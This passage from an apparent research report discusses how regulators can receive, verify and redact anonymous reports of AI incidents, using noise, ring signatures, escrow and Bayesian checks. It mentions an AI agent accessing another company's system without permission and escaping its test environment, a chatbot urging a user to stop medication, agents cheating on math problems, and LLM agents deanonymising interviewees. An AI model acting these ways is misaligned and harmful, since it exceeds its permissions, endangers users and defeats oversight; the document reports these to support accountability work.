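For example, the regulator could add a random whole number to its count before publishing it. It adds 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step. If the true count is eight, the regulator publishes "8" with probability 1/3. If the contractor had not reported, the true count would have been seven and the regulator would have published "8" with probability 1/6. One report never changes the probability of any published number by more than a factor of two, so e^ε is 2, ε is about 0.69 and δ is zero. If the developer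 already thought there was a one in eight chance that a particular contractor had reported, the published number could raise that chance to 22% at most, however much the developer knew about the other reports.

The typical error from this noise is two reports, which hardly matters in a count of 800 but could make a count of three useless. The guarantee also weakens each time the regulator publishes the same count with fresh noise. After a year of monthly releases, the factor of two could grow to 2¹², or 4,096, and anybody could average away most of the noise. A contractor who sent three reports would also have less protection than one who sent only one, because the limit applies to a single record.

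Randomised response can meet the definition. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a version in which a first coin toss decides whether to keep the true answer or replace it with the result of a second toss. The recorded answer is "yes" 75% of the time when the true answer is "yes" and 25% of the time when it is "no". The ratio is three for either recorded answer, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

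Hard garbling does not give this guarantee, because it protects only the "yes" answer. With g at 0.20, the system records "yes" for everyone who complained and for 20% of everyone else, a ratio of five. But it records "no" for 80% of people who did not complain and for nobody who did, so a recorded "no" proves that the person did not complain. The inequality would require 80% to be no greater than zero multiplied by e^ε, which is impossible for any value of ε. Adding a δ of 0.8 would satisfy the inequality but make the guarantee meaningless.

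A "no" is usually harmless to the person who gave it, but it can help an employer rule people out. Suppose one of the eight people in case A answers "yes" and the other seven answer "no". On average, the system changes 1.4 of the seven "no" answers to "yes". If the file leaks, the employer can typically rule out five or six people and is left with two or three suspects. Hard garbling is therefore weakest when the employer already knows that somebody in a small group talked.

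Protecting both answers would reduce precision further. In the example with 1,000 answers and a true rate of 7.5%, the two-coin method has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for hard garbling.

### One event and small teams

These methods measure how common a problem is, but they cannot describe one event. A survey could ask 1,000 of a developer's staff whether they had seen an AI agent enter a system without permission. A result of 7.5% would suggest that about 75 of them had, but they might all have seen the same intrusion or each a different one. The outside company in case A would still not know that an agent had entered its system, or how.

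A computer can change a "no" to a "yes" without affecting the rest of the data, but randomly changing the facts in a written account would make it false. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports about AI agents avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. A regulator could then add noise to the number of reports in each category. But another developer could not learn which safeguard failed from a category such as "unauthorised access".

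Small teams also give poor estimates. If one of the eight people in case A has a real complaint, the true rate is 12.5%. With g at 0.20 and independent garbling, the formula could give any of these results:

| Recorded complaints | Chance of this result | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −9% |
| 2 | 37% | 6% |
| 3 | 28% | 22% |
| 4 or more | 15% | 38% or higher |

A negative rate is impossible, and an estimate of 38% would suggest three complaints where there was only one. Combining answers from many teams gives a better overall estimate, as in Bangladesh, but does not show which team has the problem.

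### Use with AI staff and users

No published study appears to have used randomised response or hard garbling to ask AI staff or users about incidents. The closest use of indirect questions is in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,500 online survey workers on whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. About four-fifths took part in a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. Only some people's lists include the sensitive statement. If their average count is 2.3 and everyone else's is 2.1, the statement applies to about 20% of people. The question was about respondents' own behaviour, so the study does not show whether AI workers would report an employer this way.

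Technology companies have used related methods to study their users. Google (2014) tested a system called RAPPOR in its Chrome browser to learn how often unwanted software was hijacking people's settings. RAPPOR adds noise to each report before it leaves the user's device, so Google could estimate totals without being able to rely on any one person's answer.

Chatbot conversations are harder to protect because they consist of text. When Anthropic built *Clio* (2024), a tool that summarises how people use its Claude models, it found differential privacy difficult to apply to rich descriptions. It relied instead on several filters, including a minimum number of accounts and conversations behind each summary. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how attackers can extract private information from insights that language models generate. *Urania* (2025) offers a differential privacy guarantee for summaries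 of chatbot use, with some loss of quality. But the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so the user in case B would have weaker protection if the mental health crisis had stretched over 20 conversations.

For AI insiders, the closest proposal is *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026). It adapts Chassang and Padró i Miquel's idea to an auditor who receives insider reports and conducts many rounds of audits. Each audit gives the organisation another clue about whether somebody complained. If a complaint doubles the chance of an audit, one audit doubles the odds that somebody complained, and five audits multiply those odds by 32. The proposal limits what an organisation can learn from all the rounds combined. It is theoretical and assumes that insiders can trust the auditor with their reports.

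An organisation that surveys AI workers could try hard garbling without waiting for an auditor. It might ask whether a manager had ever told the respondent to leave a safety failure out of a report. AI engineers would probably understand the method more easily than the garment workers, who had fewer than seven years of schooling on average, but they might be quicker to doubt that the software worked as promised. The survey would need to cover whole companies or several companies together. In a safety team of 50 people with a true rate of 7.5%, independent garbling would give a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

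## Checking a report when its author is unknown

A regulator that receives a single anonymous report of an AI agent breaking into another company's system has to decide whether the report is true without being able to look up the author's job or past record. A survey of AI staff, by contrast, can still be useful with some false answers because it only estimates how common a problem is.

The regulator has to work out separately whether the event happened, whether the reporter was in a position to know about it, and whether a second report is independent of the first. An outsider repeating a rumour may be right about the event, while an engineer with full access to the logs may have misread them. Two reports may also come from the same person.

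### Did the event happen?

The easiest check is to read the report for contradictions. An investigator can check whether the model version existed on the date given, whether the steps could have happened in that order, and whether an attached log resembles other logs from the same software, all without telling anyone outside the receiving body. But this is weak evidence, because honest witnesses misremember times and someone inventing a report can easily use a chatbot to make it consistent.

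The investigator can also try to reproduce the failure, which requires precise information. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

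AI systems can behave differently each time they run, so a few failed attempts to reproduce an incident are only weak evidence against the report. If an agent leaves its test environment in one run out of 50, an investigator who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it happen. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The developer may also have changed the system by then. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after users began complaining that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. After that, outsiders with access only to the public product could no longer test the faulty version. In case B, where a chatbot made a user's mental health crisis worse, the conversation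 may have gone wrong over several weeks, and a single prompt would not recreate it. Even a successful test shows only that the system can behave as the reporter described.

Other organisations' records can show what happened. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and firms that build on the model. This makes incidents harder to detect, but it gives an investigator places to look other than the accused developer. In case A, the outside company's login records, which the contractor could not have altered, might show a connection at the time the contractor gave.

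Follow-up questions, by telephone or through an anonymous inbox, work best when the reporter already knows the answer and the investigator can check it elsewhere. In case A, for example, the investigator could ask for the name of the user account that the agent created, because the outside company can look for it. Asking the contractor to fetch another log would be a mistake, because opening it would leave a new access record. An investigator should also ask which parts of the report the reporter saw and which they inferred.

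The accused company may have an innocent explanation, such as an agreement with the outside company to test its defences. It is fair to ask the accused company before publishing anything, but its silence is weak evidence of whether the report is true. The AI Incident Database invites developers and deployers to respond publicly to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of the incidents added since it began doing so.

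Some of these checks can expose the reporter. Asking the employer for the log may be the fastest way to verify the report, but it also alerts the employer that someone has disclosed the incident.

| Check | What a good result shows | Who learns about the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for contradictions | The account is possible | Nobody new |
| Reproducing the behaviour | The system can fail this way | Nobody new, if investigators have their own access to the system |
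| Follow-up questions | The reporter knows more than the first report contained | Nobody new, though replying can leave a trace |
| Another organisation's records | Something happened at the stated time | That organisation |
| The developer's logs or reply | What happened, often in the most detail | The developer, which can start looking for the reporter |

An investigator can start at the top of the table and stop when the evidence is strong enough. This takes time, and the developer may delete its logs in the meantime. Asking the developer to keep all its agent test logs from the past three months would preserve the evidence without singling out one night, although a suspicious manager might still guess the reason for the request.

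### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief as evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each result of a check has a likelihood ratio, the chance of getting that result if the report is true divided by the chance of getting it if the report is false.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

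In case A, suppose the regulator starts with a 20% belief that the report is true, based on past experience with similar reports. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The regulator runs three checks, and all support the report.

| Result | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter describes the developer's test set-up correctly | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
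| The same agent leaves its test environment in a rerun | 50% | 25% | 2 | 60% |
| The outside company finds a matching connection | 50% | 10% | 5 | 88% |

The final odds are 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 7.5, and the probability is 7.5 / 8.5, or about 88%.

A failed check lowers the belief. If the outside company had found nothing, the likelihood ratio would have been 50% / 90%, or 0.56, and the belief would have fallen from 60% to 45%. The starting belief also matters. If it had been 5% instead of 20%, the same three successes would have raised it to only 61%. All these percentages are guesses, but writing them down makes the investigator consider how often a false report would pass each check.

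The regulator can multiply the ratios only if the checks are independent, meaning that one result does not make another more likely, either among true reports or among false ones. A reporter who works for the outside company might have noticed an unexplained connection there and blamed the developer without evidence. The connection would then match because the reporter built the story around it, so the third check's ratio would be much lower than 5.

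Copies of one story are an extreme case of dependent reports. Suppose a single report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a regulator's belief in the story from 20% to 43%. The regulator then receives the same account from a developer, a security agency and a public database. If it treats all four reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 four times and arrives at 95%. But the three extra copies would have arrived whether the story was true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the belief should stay at 43%.

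FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, could produce such copies by accident because it can send one report to many organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) states that the system delivered reports to only a few organisations when it launched in July 2026. As more join, a reference number on every copy would let recipients recognise a report they had already counted.

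Partial copies are harder to spot. If the contractor tells a colleague about the intrusion and the colleague also reports it, the regulator has two authors but only one witness. The colleague might have been almost as likely to report the story if it were false. If the chances are 30% for a true story and 25% for a false one, the ratio is 1.2, and the regulator's belief that the story is true rises only from 43% to 47%. Shared mistakes can reveal a common source. Two reports that give the same wrong version number probably come from the same source, while two real witnesses often agree about the main event but differ on the details.

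### What public databases check

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of incidents and controversies. Agarwal and Nene submitted one to each to learn how the process worked, and found that both review submissions before publishing them.

People use a web form to submit published accounts, mainly news articles, to the AI Incident Database. Its guidance asks for a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, so an entry can rest on an allegation. The database groups articles about the same event into one incident so that widely covered events don't look like many incidents. In the data that Richards and colleagues used, each incident had between one and 58 articles. But even 58 articles could all depend on one interview, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how well established the facts are.

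Editors can check whether a submission belongs in the database, but they have no power to demand a company's logs or question its staff. If anyone has investigated the facts, it has usually been the journalist. Agarwal and Nene warn that reviewers' own views and knowledge may affect what they accept and how they classify it. For example, AIAAIC listed scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions, but Agarwal and Nene thought this would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

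The databases also depend on who sends articles and what those people read. Apart from anonymous submitters, four contributors supplied about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024, and the leading sources were American and European news outlets. The databases could easily miss an incident covered only by a local paper in another language.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers far more events because it collects news automatically. According to the OECD, it listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026 and, like the other databases, groups articles about the same event into one entry. One OECD entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. The reason given for its label is that the article explicitly describes AI systems acting on their own on dating platforms. This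 only checks that the story fits the category, so the story could still be wrong.

The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security company Enkrypt AI, has a stricter rule. Each record needs a source that staff have retrieved and an exact quotation confirming what happened. The company quarantines anything it cannot verify instead of counting it, and removes duplicates by hand. The rule should keep out many invented incidents, but it would also keep out the contractor's account of case A, even if it were true, because nobody has published it.

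Relying on press reports therefore leaves out incidents that no journalist has heard about or considered newsworthy. The contractor could go to a newspaper first, but the journalist would then have to check the story, which carries the same risk of exposing the source. Social media has a related bias. Dai and colleagues note that complaints spread more easily when a fault is funny or shocking and affects many people, so a serious fault that affects few people may never attract attention.

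Technical specialists can check some unpublished reports. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts the CERT Coordination Center, says experts there will review flaws reported through FLARE-AI, examine them across different AI products and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. This suits faults that experts can reproduce, but it would be less useful for a claim that managers knew about an intrusion and hid it.

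### Pooling many reports

When a problem affects many users, a receiving body may not need to prove each report. Dai and colleagues propose a system in which people report bad experiences with one AI product, and an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body.

Dai and colleagues draw their main comparison with a US system that collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Officials look for a vaccine and a side effect that appear together unusually often, then investigate further. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk seemed limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that analysing the reports by demographic group from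 the start could have shown this sooner.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may get the customer an answer, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had resulted from patterns in the complaints, even though academics had found worrying trends in the same data.

Suppose a chatbot provider normally receives 20 reports a week that its chatbot told someone to stop taking medicine, and after an update it receives 60. Investigators pick 15 of the 60 at random and ask for the transcripts. The transcripts confirm 12 of the reports, which suggests that about 48 of the 60 are genuine. The sample is small, so the true number could be lower, but it is very likely above 30, still well over the usual 20. The investigators have good evidence of an increase after checking only a quarter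 of the reports.

Anyone checking the reports would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a news story that encouraged people to report old experiences. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that people might manipulate the system, as in "review bombing", when a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews. Some groups of users may report more readily than others. A developer that ran the system could hide the findings, while an independent group could run out of money. Dai and colleagues found no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

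Pooled reports can contain very little personal information. Dai and colleagues describe a method for detecting discrimination in decisions such as bank loans, in which people who believe they have been harmed report only their demographic details. The user in case B could similarly add to a count of mental health harms without handing over the whole chat log, unless investigators picked that report for checking. Pooling helps much less in case A, which is a single event with at most eight direct witnesses.

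### Proving access without giving a name

If reports are fully anonymous, one person can send many of them, and an outsider can pose as an employee. AIWI's survey of AI staff tries to catch impostors with questions about trivial details that only insiders should know. Cryptography offers stronger proof that someone belongs to a group, without revealing which member they are.

A signer creates an ordinary digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, introduced ring signatures, which prove that the holder of one of several private keys signed a message without revealing which one. In the paper's example, a cabinet member wants to show a journalist that a leak came from the cabinet. The member can sign the leak without the other members' cooperation or knowledge.

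The contractor in case A could produce a ring signature as follows:

1. The contractor obtains the public keys of all eight people with access to the logs.
2. For each of the other seven people, the contractor's software picks a random number x and scrambles it with that person's public key to get y. Anyone can scramble a number this way, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble one.
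3. The software puts the seven scrambled numbers into an equation that depends on the text of the report, and calculates the eighth number that would make the equation hold.
4. The contractor's private key unscrambles this eighth number.
5. The signature lists all eight unscrambled numbers. Anyone can scramble them again with the public keys and confirm that they satisfy the equation.

In symbols, gᵢ is the scrambling operation for person i, so yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ), and the signature is valid if C(y₁, …, y₈) = v. The report's text determines how C combines the numbers, and v is a value that the signer picks and includes in the signature. Completing step 4 requires at least one of the eight private keys. All eight values of x look equally random, so even an employer that seized every private key could not tell from the signature who made it.

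The signature proves that the report's author belongs to the group, but not that they read the logs or are telling the truth. In a small group it may also put the contractor in greater danger, by narrowing the developer's search from perhaps 60 people, including colleagues who had heard about the intrusion, to eight. The contractor could instead form a ring from all 400 of the developer's engineers, but the signature would then show only that one of them wrote the report. The receiving body can reduce the danger by checking the signature and never passing it on.

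Anonymous credentials, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s, can prove a wider range of facts. An issuer, such as an employer or a professional body, signs a digital statement that a person holds a certain job. The person later produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The receiving body learns that the reporter holds a valid credential, for example in AI safety testing, but even the issuer cannot tell whose it is. Some designs also allow each credential only one use for a given purpose, so one person cannot pose as several people.

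The issuer should routinely give credentials to everyone eligible. If only people who planned to report something requested them, the issuer's records would show who the likely reporters were. An employer could also identify a reporter by signing each person's credential with a different key, so the software has to check that all the credentials were signed with the same key. Even with these precautions, a proof that the reporter belongs to a three-person testing team would narrow the possible authors to three people.

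Many people could more easily prove that they have a company email address. The simplest method is for the receiving body to send a code to the address, but the body then learns who the reporter is, and the message passes through the employer's mail server. A newer method uses the digital signatures that most mail servers already attach to messages. With software such as ZK Email, the reporter can prove that the company's server signed an old message addressed to somebody at the company, without revealing the recipient's name or the text.

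This method creates no new email, but former employees and anyone who has obtained a copy of the file may also have old messages. The proof does not show that the reporter had access to a particular log. It hides the reporter well among 3,000 addresses at a large company, but poorly among ten at a start-up.

None of these methods can establish that two reports are independent. Some ring signatures are "linkable", so a receiving body can tell whether the same unknown person signed both reports. But two different people may still have got the story from the same source.

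### Holding a report until another arrives

When several people have seen the same problem, each may wait for somebody else to report it first. Report escrow addresses this by keeping a report sealed until a set condition is met, usually a second report about the same party. Law professor Ian Ayres and researcher Cait Unkovic proposed such arrangements in *Information Escrows* (2012). In one of their main examples, an employee would give a sexual harassment complaint to an intermediary, which would forward it only if somebody else complained about the same person, so that nobody would have to accuse a powerful manager alone.

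Escrow can also help with checking, because each person writes their account before learning that anyone else has complained. Two sealed accounts that agree are therefore better evidence than a second report sent after the first has appeared in the news. The two people may still have talked before they wrote, so agreement does not prove that their accounts are independent.

Callisto, a US nonprofit that supports survivors of sexual assault, developed an escrow system in which the operator could not read sealed reports. Anjana Rajan, Lucy Qin and colleagues described its cryptography in 2018. A survivor enters something that identifies the accused person, such as a social media profile address. The system turns this into secret values without revealing the address to its servers, and the same address always produces the same values.

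Those values define a straight line, and each survivor's report contains a different point on it. The key to the sealed information is the value at which the line crosses the vertical axis. For example, if the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7. The first survivor's point is (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through this point, so it reveals nothing about the key. A second survivor names the same person and gets the point (5, 22). Two points are enough to calculate that the slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3 and the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The real system uses enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. A counsellor can then contact each survivor separately and explain their legal options.

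Psst, a nonprofit for technology workers, does something similar with less automation. It stores encrypted accounts from employees who are uneasy about their work, and its staff connect people who have similar complaints, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). The employees can then approach a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress as a group, with free advice from lawyers. In August 2025 Psst had a staff of five and was developing an algorithm to do the matching. Until then, staff presumably had to read enough of each account to compare it with others, so Psst required more trust from the people reporting than Callisto's design did.

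AI incidents are harder to match than accusations against a person. If the system matched all reports about the same developer, it would match a complaint about an intrusion with one about biased hiring software. If it required the same agent and the same date, it would miss a pair in which one person had the date wrong. Matching on the outside company's name might work well in case A. A human reader could recognise that two different descriptions refer to the same event, which is an advantage of Psst's present method.

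A second report may never come. In case A, if each of the other seven people independently has a 10% chance of filing one, there is a 52% chance that the contractor's report will be opened. If each has a 2% chance, the chance of opening is 13%. Boudreau and colleagues' estimates for the Bangladeshi garment firm suggest that second reports can be uncommon. A sealed report also warns nobody while the agent is still running. An escrow service could let the reporter set a date for releasing the report even if no second report has arrived, and could advise people not to use escrow for urgent dangers.

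The service must also ensure that the two reports come from different people. Otherwise one person could open a sealed accusation by filing a second one under another identity. Single-use credentials could prevent this, but they wouldn't stop two people from agreeing to make the same false accusation.

### False and machine-written reports

People could always send false reports, but language models have made plausible ones very easy to write. The maintainers of curl, free data-transfer software that a huge number of programs depend on, ran into this problem early. They paid rewards for reports of software security faults rather than AI incidents.

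In May 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project was "effectively being DDoSed", comparing the number of bad reports to an attack that overwhelms a server with traffic. Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that everyone who submitted a report would have to state whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect a series of questions to test whether they understood the report. The project would instantly ban anyone who sent what it judged to be "AI slop". Stenberg added that the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help.

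That was soon out of date, because later in 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find problems in curl that led to dozens of fixes. Bad reports also kept coming. Stenberg later wrote that fewer than 5% of reports since the start of 2025 had described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

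A drop of that size means much more work for whoever checks the reports. If each report takes three hours to check, maintainers work 20 hours for every real fault when 15% of reports are valid, and 60 hours when 5% are. Honest reporters suffer too, because many false reports lower the belief that an investigator should start with. In case A, this could lower the starting belief from 20% to 5%, and three successful checks would then raise it to only 61% instead of 88%.

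Some of curl's defences would work badly for anonymous reports about AI. A ban matters to a researcher with a reputation on a reporting platform, but an anonymous sender can open another inbox. The question about AI use could also put honest people in a difficult position, because an employee who had a chatbot rewrite a report to disguise their writing style would have to answer "yes" even if everything in it were true. A receiving body would do better to judge a report by what it can check, such as a prompt that reproduces the failure or a connection time that another company may have recorded. Because a language model can invent a log file, a match with records that the reporter could not have produced has become more valuable.

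Some false reports are malicious. An employee might accuse a rival, or a company might invent an incident to get a competitor investigated. A receiving body can limit the damage by not naming or punishing anyone based on a single unsupported account. It should also distinguish between reports it has disproved and those it could not confirm, because an honest reporter may have had no more evidence to give.

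### AI agents as reporters

Since September 2026, AI agents have had two hotlines for reporting suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, created the AI Contact Hotline. The other is the AI Agent Hotline. People can also submit reports to both by hand, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*.

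The recipient of a report may not know whether its author is an AI agent, a person pretending to be one, or an agent that a person has told what to write. The security expert Bruce Schneier received two emails whose authors described themselves as autonomous AI agents. When a reader suggested that a person might be behind such messages, Schneier replied in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* that this was possible and that both emails read like AI writing. Even if software wrote the emails, a person may have decided to send them.

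An agent's instructions also affect how much weight its report deserves. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* says the AI Agent Hotline offers text that developers can copy into their agents' instructions, which tells the agents to report credible signs of unauthorised access immediately. An agent with such instructions may report many harmless events. An attacker could also plant a false story where the agent will read it, causing a properly working agent to report something that never happened. The full record of what the agent read and did is stronger evidence than its message, but the agent's operator usually holds that record, and asking for it reveals to the operator that a report exists.

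Independence is a particular problem with reports from agents. Heute counted three so far, two of them about the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. If those two came from copies of one model that had read the same logs, they might share a misunderstanding and add little more than a single report would.

A Google DeepMind experiment illustrates how quickly agents can follow one another. Researchers gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems, and some discovered a way to cheat. After one agent publicly denounced the cheating, more and more agents joined the denunciation, according to the lead researcher, quoted in Diario Popular. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* reports that the whistleblowers eventually outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14. Some agents checked the false proofs themselves, which is evidence of cheating. Any that only repeated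 the accusation added no evidence, so an investigator could not treat the 24 as separate witnesses.

A lack of reports from agents also proves little. In the Hugging Face case, only about five or six agents out of thousands considered raising the alarm, and none did, according to a researcher quoted by Cadena 3.

Agents can also produce far more false reports than people can. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* warns that a faulty or malicious agent could flood a hotline to mislead researchers or paralyse legitimate systems. Agents may also report humans, and Lionel Levine, a Cornell University mathematics professor quoted by Cadena 3, warns that there are many grey areas and that people should not have to fear that an AI will call the police over something they told it. A hotline could reduce both dangers by treating an agent's report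 only as a reason to check other records, and taking no action against anyone until those records support the report.

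## Removing identifying details from reports and chat logs

After checking a report, a receiving body may want to share the lessons with other developers or the public, but it first has to decide which details to remove. This depends on what readers already know. A stranger could not tell who was driving the speeding train in NASA's de-identified example, but if the railroad records train speeds, a manager could search for trains that went 2 mph over the limit and might find only one.

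### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an email address, points to one person by itself, while indirect identifiers must be combined to do so. For example, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States.

For data in tables, a common measure of this risk is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same combination of indirect identifiers as at least k − 1 other rows. If q(r) is the combination in row r, then for every r,

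number of rows s with q(s) = q(r) ≥ k

Suppose a table lists four reporters: a harp teacher aged 34 and a violin teacher aged 37, both from Norwich, and a nurse aged 52 and a paramedic aged 58, both from Ipswich. Every row is unique, so k is 1. If the receiving body changes the jobs to "music teacher" and "health worker" and gives ages in ten-year bands, each row matches one other and k is 2. A reader looking for the harp teacher can no longer tell which of two rows is the right one. But if both rows record a stay in a psychiatric hospital, the reader still learns that the harp teacher stayed in one.

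To use the measure, somebody must also decide which columns a reader might recognise. That is manageable in a table with three columns, but almost any phrase in a written account can help identify its author. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) gives an example from an invented company. In the first version of an employee's report, a named manager pours resin into the sink of a particular room on 24 January. The second version replaces the manager's name with a position and adds that this happened "after our group meeting". From the word "our", the company can work out that the author is one of five people in the manager's group. If only one of them stayed behind after the meeting, k falls to 1, so the version without the manager's name may put the reporter in more danger than the first.

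In the third version, somebody pours a liquid into a "recepticle" somewhere in the company. This description could have come from any employee and is too vague to investigate, yet colleagues might still recognise the writer by the spelling mistake.

### Editing a paragraph from case B

Suppose that the user in case B, whose chatbot worsened a mental health crisis, sends a report containing this paragraph:

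> I teach the harp in Norwich. In January I told the chatbot that I had been in St Bride's hospital with bipolar disorder. At 2.40 a.m. on 3 March I asked version 4.1 whether I still needed my lithium. It said, "You are not ill. Dr Lindqvist is afraid of who you are becoming." I stopped taking it. My sister Marta, who has the same illness, found me in a bad state nine days later.

A cautious editor might make these changes:

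| Original detail | Edited version | What the change protects | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the harp in Norwich | Works in education | The user, because few people fit the original | Very little |
| January; hospital; bipolar disorder | Had mentioned a serious mental illness some weeks earlier | The user's medical history | Whether the chatbot had enough information to recognise the danger, and how long ago it received it |
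| 2.40 a.m. on 3 March | One night | The user, whose account was active then | The matching server record, and whether the failure followed an update |
| Version 4.1 | A recent version | The user, slightly, by hiding the period | The means to test the same model |
| Lithium | Medication | The user's treatment | How dangerous it was to stop |
| The chatbot's exact words | It denied the illness and questioned the doctor's motives | The user, if anyone has seen or can search for the sentence | How firmly the chatbot put it, and the wording that a safety filter missed |
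| Dr Lindqvist | A doctor | The doctor, and the user as one of the doctor's patients | A witness to the user's condition |
| Marta; same illness; nine days | A relative, later | The sister and her diagnosis | Another witness, and the time between the advice and the harm |

The edited paragraph reads:

> I work in education. I told the chatbot about a serious mental illness. One night some weeks later, I asked a recent version whether I still needed my medication. It denied that I was ill and questioned my doctor's motives. I stopped taking the medication. A relative later found me in a bad state.

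These cuts would protect the user from most strangers, but another developer could do little with the report except add one to a count of similar cases. Some of the cuts were also unnecessary. If three million people used version 4.1 over four months, the version number would barely help identify the user, and the editor could put it back. But if the provider withdrew the version after nine days, the number would narrow the date to those nine days. The editor could also replace dates with intervals, such as "seven weeks after mentioning the illness" and "nine days later", which preserve the order of events and the evidence that the chatbot had access to the user's history.

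The chatbot's exact words are harder to deal with. A loose paraphrase could hide the difference between "You are not ill", which is a flat denial, and "some people find they no longer need it", which would be a different kind of failure. But if the report quotes the chatbot, the provider could search its stored conversations for the sentence and find the account almost at once, and a friend who had seen a screenshot could recognise it too. Keeping the quotation and removing the doctor's name would be reasonable if the user is mainly worried about strangers, but not if they want to remain unknown to the provider.

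### What language models can work out

Identifying someone from a redacted text used to take a skilled person many hours. Several research teams have tested how well AI agents with web search can do it, mostly on a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. In the interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing them.

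In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out 24 of the scientists' interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications. Li checked its seven high-confidence matches by hand and accepted six. Some were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

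Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li reported the findings to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had consented to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. A body that receives incident reports and makes a similar promise needs redaction that prevents people from being identified.

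In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to identify the interviewees in 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 82% (9/11), and its recall, the share of all 33 people it correctly named, was 27% (9/33). Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, so both figures rest on the researchers' judgement.

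A second test gave firmer evidence. The researchers took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had publicly linked their accounts, so the researchers knew the right answers, and they removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The system made about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones, a recall of 45.1% at 99% precision. An older method that did not use language models had a recall of 0.1%. People who openly link their accounts may be less careful about what they post than people trying to hide, so recall could be lower for incident reporters.

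Precision would also be lower if many of the people were not among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who do have a match among the candidates, T is the share of those people whom the system names correctly, W is the share of them for whom it gives a wrong name, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it gives any name. Suppose T is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If only one person in 100 does, precision is 31%, and more than two-thirds of the names belong to people who wrote nothing. An attacker can demand stronger evidence before naming anyone, but then finds fewer people.

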